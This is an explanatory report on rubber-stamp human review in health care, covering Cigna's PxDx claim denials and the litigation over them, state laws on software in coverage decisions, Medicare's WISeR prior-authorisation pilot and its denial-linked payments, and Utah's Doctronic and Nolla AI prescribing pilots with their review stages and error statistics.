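The average doesn't show that every claim got the same treatment. If the doctors had spent a full minute on one claim in every hundred, the other 99 would still have averaged 0.6 seconds. The average also doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. A doctor who knows that a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis could reject 50 such claims at once and be right about nearly all of them. Similarly, a radiologist who signs an accurate AI's reports without reading them will usually be right.

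### Cigna's defence

Cigna replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that PxDx is simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI and is applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It pays 94% of the claims automatically. If 300,000 denials were the other 6%, about five million claims went through PxDx in those two months. Cigna also says that the patient has already had the treatment, that the doctor can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code, and that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a PxDx denial.

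Most of this concerns whether the denials were reasonable, but accounts also conflict on whether anyone reviewed them. Cigna maintains that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether services were medically necessary, but denied that it is an "algorithm". Looking up a code in a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though it isn't machine learning, and the label doesn't change the position of the doctor who signs the denials.

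A system like PxDx is defensible, because a published list treats everyone alike and paying a doctor to study every bill for a vitamin D test would waste money. But an insurer using such a system could state in the denial letter that a computer had applied a rule, instead of including the signature of a doctor who had made no clinical decision.

### Why the law wanted a doctor

Many states require a clinician to review insurance denials. In California, only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The rule doesn't apply to approvals, so insurers may use software to approve any number of requests. Denials require a clinician's judgment because a patient's history may justify care that a general policy doesn't cover. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors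 to examine patient records, consult the coverage policy and use their expertise.

A medical licence shows that the signer is able to review a claim, but it provides little reason to do so. Cigna paid the medical directors and sent each a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. L, the signer's expected loss from an uncaught error in the first section's model, was close to zero for these doctors. Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, and the federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, generally lets them recover wrongly denied benefits but not compensation for the resulting harm. A radiologist went to prison for signing reports on scans he had not opened, but he had billed for those readings, whereas a medical director does not bill the patient.

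The insurer had a financial reason to avoid review. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to deny them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would then deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and it added the test. If reviewing each of those claims had cost $200, the reviews would have cost $3.56 million, so Cigna would have saved money only by denying the claims without reading the files.

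Cigna responds that the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire Cigna only to administer the plan. But an administrator that keeps costs down is more attractive to employers, and where Cigna is the insurer, it benefits directly from lower medical costs. Muney was certain that PxDx had helped the company's bottom line.

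### How far appeals make up for missing review

Patients can appeal, and a person then finally reviews the file. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a $350 claim, every appeal succeeds, and each appeal costs the insurer $300 to handle. If 5% of patients appeal, the insurer avoids paying an average of $332.50 per wrong denial and spends $15 on appeals. Wrong denials would stop saving the insurer money only if more than about 54% of patients appealed.

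Appeals also give a poor estimate of how many denials are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In 2023 the Republican chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna that the high rate of successful appeals suggested policyholders were paying for care the insurer should have covered, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). The suspicion is fair, but a high success rate doesn't show how common wrong denials are. If patients appeal 50 of 1,000 denials and win 40, the success rate is 80%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 4% to 99%, because nobody has reviewed the other 950. An independent doctor who reviewed a random sample of 400 denials could estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

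### The lawsuit against Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and others sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in a proposed class action. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors made that decision because they used the PxDx algorithm. The judge held that nobody could reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He rejected the same argument under California's rule on who may deny care, and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

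This is the clearest statement by an American court that a signature alone is not a decision. But at that stage the judge had to assume the patients' account of PxDx was true, and no court has yet found that it is.

The ruling also shows how hard it is for patients to learn how an insurer reached its decision. Cigna said in a sworn statement that it sends a distinctive letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to Kisting-Leung or two of the other patients. The three patients had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their claims about PxDx. He also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. The remaining claims mostly seek to make Cigna change its process.

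The ruling removed three of the six patients from the case, and a fourth left in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed the same month, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and is sharing witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the patients ask the court to certify a class by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the first complaint.

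### State laws written for software

California's legislature responded to AI in coverage decisions with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The older rule specified who may deny care, and SB 1120 adds that this person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Software that helps with such decisions must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on data about groups.

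Other states have since passed their own versions, with different emphases.

| Law | In force | Rule for denials | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed professional decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances | Regulators may inspect the software |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make a denial "wholly or partly" | The insurance commissioner may audit the software's use at any time |
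| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny care or replace the health professional's role | Regulators may inspect the software, and insurers must review its performance at least quarterly |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent judgement | None specific to software |

A medical director who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would have trouble claiming to have complied with any of these laws. The Texas wording may go furthest. If software picks out the claims to deny and a doctor signs the denials, the software has arguably "partly" made them, although an insurer would reply that the software only recommended them.

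None of the four sets a minimum time for a review, requires a log of which records the signer opened, or has an outside doctor re-examine a random sample of denials. California comes closest on records, but a medical director who glances at a one-paragraph AI-written summary could claim to have considered the patient's history. A regulator could start by counting the denials each medical director signs. At five minutes per denial, a director can review 96 in an eight-hour day, or about 1,900 in a month of 20 working days. A director who signs many more than that should have to explain how. As with radiologists, a count would catch only the extreme cases.

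There has been little enforcement. Axios reported in 2023 that California's insurance department was coordinating with other states to investigate the allegations about PxDx, but no public penalty appears to have followed. States also don't appear to have publicly penalised any insurer under the newer laws for letting doctors sign software's denials unread. So far the pressure has come mainly from patients' lawsuits, but ERISA limits both state regulation and those lawsuits. State insurance laws generally don't apply to plans in which the employer pays the medical bills itself, which cover most workers with employer insurance. In the Cigna case, the judge agreed that ERISA overrides state-law claims for lost benefits.

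### WISeR: a share of what Medicare doesn't pay

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began requiring approval for more than a dozen kinds of procedure in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. They include steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, which CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. Six technology companies, one for each state, screen the requests with AI and their own clinicians.

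A doctor can request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS sets out how the companies earn their money in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). For each advance request that a company turns down, and that stays turned down, it receives

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

where B is what Medicare typically spends on that service in the area, leaving out the patient's share, and d is the proportion of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company gets a quarter of the remainder, multiplied by q, which depends on its quality score. If B is $2,000 and d is 10%, a company with a good score earns $450. For an approval it earns nothing.

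This is an unusual way to pay a reviewer. Laws on prior authorisation generally restrict pay that depends on the decision, according to the law firm guide *CMS Payment Model Navigator*. The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of the reviews.

The quality score changes the payment only slightly. A company keeps the full amount if it earns at least 85% of the available quality points, loses 5% if it earns between 60% and 84%, and loses 10% below that. A company that starts denying more requests and drops from the top band to the bottom still earns more if its payable denials rise by more than about 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). CMS can also withhold all payment or expel a company for poor performance, which is a much stronger threat if CMS is willing to carry it out.

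### WISeR's safeguards

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* does not allow software alone to deny a request. An appropriately licensed clinician must conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria. But the clinician works for the company, which earns money only when the clinician agrees with a denial. CMS's guide does not set a minimum time for the review or require the company to record which documents the clinician opened.

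The other safeguards are more substantial than anything in PxDx:

- The company normally has three days to decide, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
- A doctor can resubmit a request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. If the company approves a request resubmitted within 120 days, it loses its payment.
- The company earns at most one payment for a series of requests for the same service and patient, so a second refusal brings in nothing more.
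- CMS audits decisions, and takes back the payment if someone wins an appeal against the denied claim.
- Since July 2026, doctors with at least 10 requests and a 90% approval rate have been able to qualify for an exemption. The company's own decisions determine who reaches 90%.

CMS argues that companies have reason to get the first decision right because they bear the cost of every resubmission. Whether this incentive is enough depends on how many doctors resubmit. Suppose a wrong denial earns the company $450 if it stands, the clinician's review costs $50, and handling a successful resubmission costs another $50. If a share s of wrong denials are reversed, the company gains an average of 450(1 − s) − 50 − 50s, or 400 − 500s, dollars per wrong denial. The company therefore profits from wrong denials unless doctors get at least 80% of them reversed.

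A formal appeal is harder than a resubmission because a doctor cannot appeal until Medicare has denied a claim, which means first performing the procedure without knowing whether anyone will pay for it. Few doctors are likely to take that risk with an expensive implant, and if the doctor and patient give up, the company does not have to pay.

### WISeR's first eleven months

Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) summarises a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the pilot states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The fall was immediate, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to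 an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The data include patients who aren't on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

The pilot therefore reduces the use of these services. The study doesn't show how much of the care patients didn't receive was wasteful, or how much of the drop came from denials rather than from delays and doctors who stopped submitting requests. The companies earn nothing when a doctor doesn't submit a request.

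The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained letters that describe a chaotic start. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS had confronted four of the six companies by the end of March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's company had sent no decision letters, and Ohio's had missed an extended deadline to open its online portal. In Washington, CMS questioned the company's "denial patterns", the only one of these complaints that bears directly on whether clinicians were reviewing denials properly. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed the problems largely on a rushed launch.

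In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) also describes reports of patient harm in about 1,000 pages of earlier records. These are complaints, and nobody has yet published an independent review of a random sample of WISeR denials. The letters and the study also don't show how often a clinician overruled software that recommended a denial, which would be the most direct evidence of genuine review.

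*The Secret Plan to Hand Your Medicare Over to AI* (Wolf, 2026), a critical account on an advocacy site, reports that CMS has considered an internal plan to extend the WISeR pilot to cancer care, heart procedures and emergency air transport. Congress may end the pilot before then. The Senate voted 46–50 along party lines in July against taking up a repeal. A month earlier, a Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the ban did not become law. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats, who pushed for the repeal, take control of both chambers in January.

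## Utah's prescribing pilots: human review that shrinks in stages

A prescription normally needs a licensed person's approval, but in 2026 Utah began letting a few companies work towards having their software issue some prescriptions without it. Doctors approve every prescription at first, then review them after the pharmacy has received them, and finally check only a sample.

### Why a prescription needs a licensed person

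Under US federal law, a pharmacy may supply certain drugs only if a licensed practitioner prescribes them, and each state decides who may prescribe. The rule exists because a drug that is safe for one patient can be dangerous for another. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licences, explained in a letter that even a refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the treatment still works.

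Doctronic, the first company in Utah's programme, argued in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, the fair comparison for its AI is a busy doctor clicking through refill requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes a similar approach to whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record, weighing the benefits of access against the information that American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

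### What the state waives

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, the state can extend it twice, and the office can end it at any time for any reason.

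Doctronic's terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division makes two main promises:

- It will not penalise the use of Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals as unlicensed practice.
- It will not discipline a clinician working for Doctronic who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient.

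The protection for named prescribers matters because every prescription in the pilots carries a licensed doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says a doctor approves each refill either directly or through a protocol that doctors set for the AI. In the later stages, the signature therefore certifies only the protocol, and nobody may have examined the patient's case. Doctors already authorise some care this way, such as vaccinations under a standing order, but a nurse or pharmacist usually sees the patient. Retinal screening without a signature makes it clearer who made the decision.

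The office also tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the Doctronic agreement, which protects doctors from discipline if they let prescriptions go out under their names without reviewing them, although patients can still sue.

### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic's service went live in January 2026. A renewal has four steps:

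1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records.
3. The AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not change a dose or start a new drug.

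The original list had 191 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also excluded injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The state later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. A doctor renewing the drug remotely can't either, but might look up a recent reading in the patient's record.

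### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and goes further, because its AI starts treatment. An adult in Utah submits photographs of their face and answers questions, and the software chooses from a short list of approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause serious birth defects. It must also turn away or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

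These limits make a serious mistake much less likely than with a blood thinner. But the AI also has to make a diagnosis, while Doctronic's AI starts from one a clinician has already made.

The table compares the review stages. Nolla's are as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports them.

| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
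| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample, afterwards | 5% to 10% a month | A weekly sample |

Doctronic originally needed only 250 reviewed patients in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 191 drugs, so the state's switch to 250 prescriptions per group was an improvement.

Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The state's general description of such pilots lists weekly reviews, then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. Under that description, two independent Utah doctors must also approve each prescription in the first stage.

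### Who pays the reviewing doctors

The doctors who review Doctronic's renewals are its employees or contractors. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a guide from the law firm Dinsmore. If a doctor's time costs $5 a minute, $4 covers 48 seconds of review and leaves nothing for identity checks, software or insurance. Once doctors review only one renewal in ten, the company collects $40 for each one they review, enough for eight minutes.

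Nolla's price starts at $4.99 a month, so in the first stage a patient's first payment would cover about 30 seconds from each of two doctors. At these prices, neither company can easily afford careful review of every case for long. Both therefore have a strong interest in their doctors agreeing with the AI often, because the state uses the agreement rate to decide when review can shrink.

### Doctronic's first results

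Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months, when doctors were still reviewing every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations.

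Doctors agreed with 91% of Doctronic's recommended renewals after one review, and with 97% after a second doctor reviewed the rejected cases. For every 1,000 renewals, the first doctor approved 910 and the second approved 60 of the remaining 90. Because the second doctor saw only rejected cases, the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If that doctor had also checked the 910 approvals and questioned 5% of them, about 45 more renewals would have been in doubt. The choice of figure could determine whether a system advances, because the state's benchmark for pilots like Nolla's is 95% agreement, which Doctronic would miss at 91% and meet at 97%.

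The AI declined to recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But the extra approvals would be borderline cases, and the earlier results provide little evidence of how well the AI handles those.

Doctors also judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have no way to notice. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for the company, although the state has started an independent review.

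The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

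Doctronic has also advertised that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study behind that figure, which compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. The 91% from the pilot is more relevant because it concerns actual renewals.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases establish

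Doctors could check 100 prescriptions and find no errors even if the AI's true error rate were 3%, though this would be surprising. If the error rate is p, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)^100, which is just under 5% when p is 3%. Statisticians call the error rate at which this chance is exactly 5% the 95% upper bound. For n prescriptions with no errors, it is roughly 3/n.

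| Cases checked, no errors | Upper bound on error rate | Errors per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 119 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

Five hundred cases without an error would be reassuring for acne cream, where most mistakes cause a rash or a month of ineffective treatment, but much less reassuring for a blood thinner. Showing that errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 prescriptions takes about 30,000 cases without an error.

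These figures assume that the doctors find every error. If they catch only half, the upper bound is 5.9% after 100 clean cases and 1.2% after 500. A second reviewer would lower these bounds, but by less if both doctors see the AI's recommendation first.

A run without errors is also unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. The state will therefore have to decide which disagreements reflect dangerous mistakes and which reflect differences of opinion.

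To advance, a pilot like Nolla's must also have no missed "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should prevent the AI from prescribing. The number of patients with such a condition matters more here than the total number of patients. If 25 of 500 patients have one and the AI catches all 25, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as 11%. The state could learn more by having actors pose as patients who mention a pregnancy or a dangerous drug combination.

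Sampling in the last stage has the same weakness as the rescreening of smears. If ten of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a random 10% sample will include none of them about a third of the time.

### Stopping rules and insurance

For pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns the system to full review by doctors. Companies also file regular reports on agreement rates, complaints and cases passed to doctors. These rules work best for harm that shows up quickly, but a patient whose blood pressure drug has stopped working may feel fine for years.

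Before enrolling anyone, a company must either buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI, as Doctronic has done, or insure itself. Self-insurance protects patients less if the company is small.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Most medical AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with the doctor. But Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be.

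### The medical board's objection

The medical board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

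That answered the worry about immediate danger but not the board's main argument, that each refill needs a clinician's judgement, because the programme is meant to test whether the state can stop requiring that judgement. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group. The law firm Hooper Lundy writes in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) that similar disputes may arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have comparable programmes.

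The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe, and that tests should also look for clinically important problems the system misses. It opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. The AMA's John Whyte noted in Fortune that if the AI were wrong in only 0.8% of cases, a million renewals would still include 8,000 errors. Neither objection shows that doctors do better, and nobody has published a comparison with ordinary refills in Utah. Some patients also go without their drugs when renewals are slow, so keeping the doctor's approval has a drawback too.

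Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. It is unclear whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, or whether federal law allows anything other than a licensed human to prescribe.

### How licensing works elsewhere

Other states mostly keep the clinician responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a reason, and that following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. But the federation also expects a doctor who departs from the AI's advice to document why, which makes agreeing less work than disagreeing.

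Texas requires clinicians to review records created with AI, as the first section described. According to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), California instead requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A clinic that wants to avoid this notice has a reason to pay for review, but also a reason to have someone click "approve" on messages they have barely read.

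Licensing law can also apply when no clinician is involved. California's *AB 489* gives health licensing boards power over AI products that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional. The bill's author was concerned that chatbots can convincingly mimic one, according to an analysis by the Medical Board of California (2025). Pennsylvania has taken action against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, for unlicensed practice. Utah agreed not to enforce the same kind of prohibition against Doctronic. An unlicensed-practice case generally doesn't require proof that anyone was hurt, so a state can act early to stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor. However, such a case doesn't provide a doctor to check the chatbot's advice.

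### Licensing the software itself

Some proposals would give AI a legal status of its own. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in 2025, would count an AI product as a prescribing practitioner if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it to prescribe. That would settle one of Gerke's questions. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Bressman and colleagues raised the broader idea of licensing AI as a medical practitioner.

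Utah's agreements already resemble a temporary licence. The company must pass a period of supervised practice, its software may treat only certain conditions, and the state can withdraw permission. A permanent licence could add a large exam made up of cases with known answers. Software can take such an exam in an afternoon and repeat it after every update.

The board would have to repeat the examination because software changes more abruptly than a doctor does. A licence based on 500 clean cases gives a board little evidence about a new version that approves more requests. Software can also repeat an error many more times. If a flaw affects one renewal in 500, a doctor who renews 5,000 prescriptions a year makes ten such errors, while software that renews a million makes 2,000. But correcting the software fixes the flaw for everyone.

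Medical boards are better prepared to discipline doctors than to inspect software, for which they would need technical staff. Their members are also mostly clinicians, whose profession could lose paid work to a licensed machine. Their safety objections may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than the company or its competitors run the tests.
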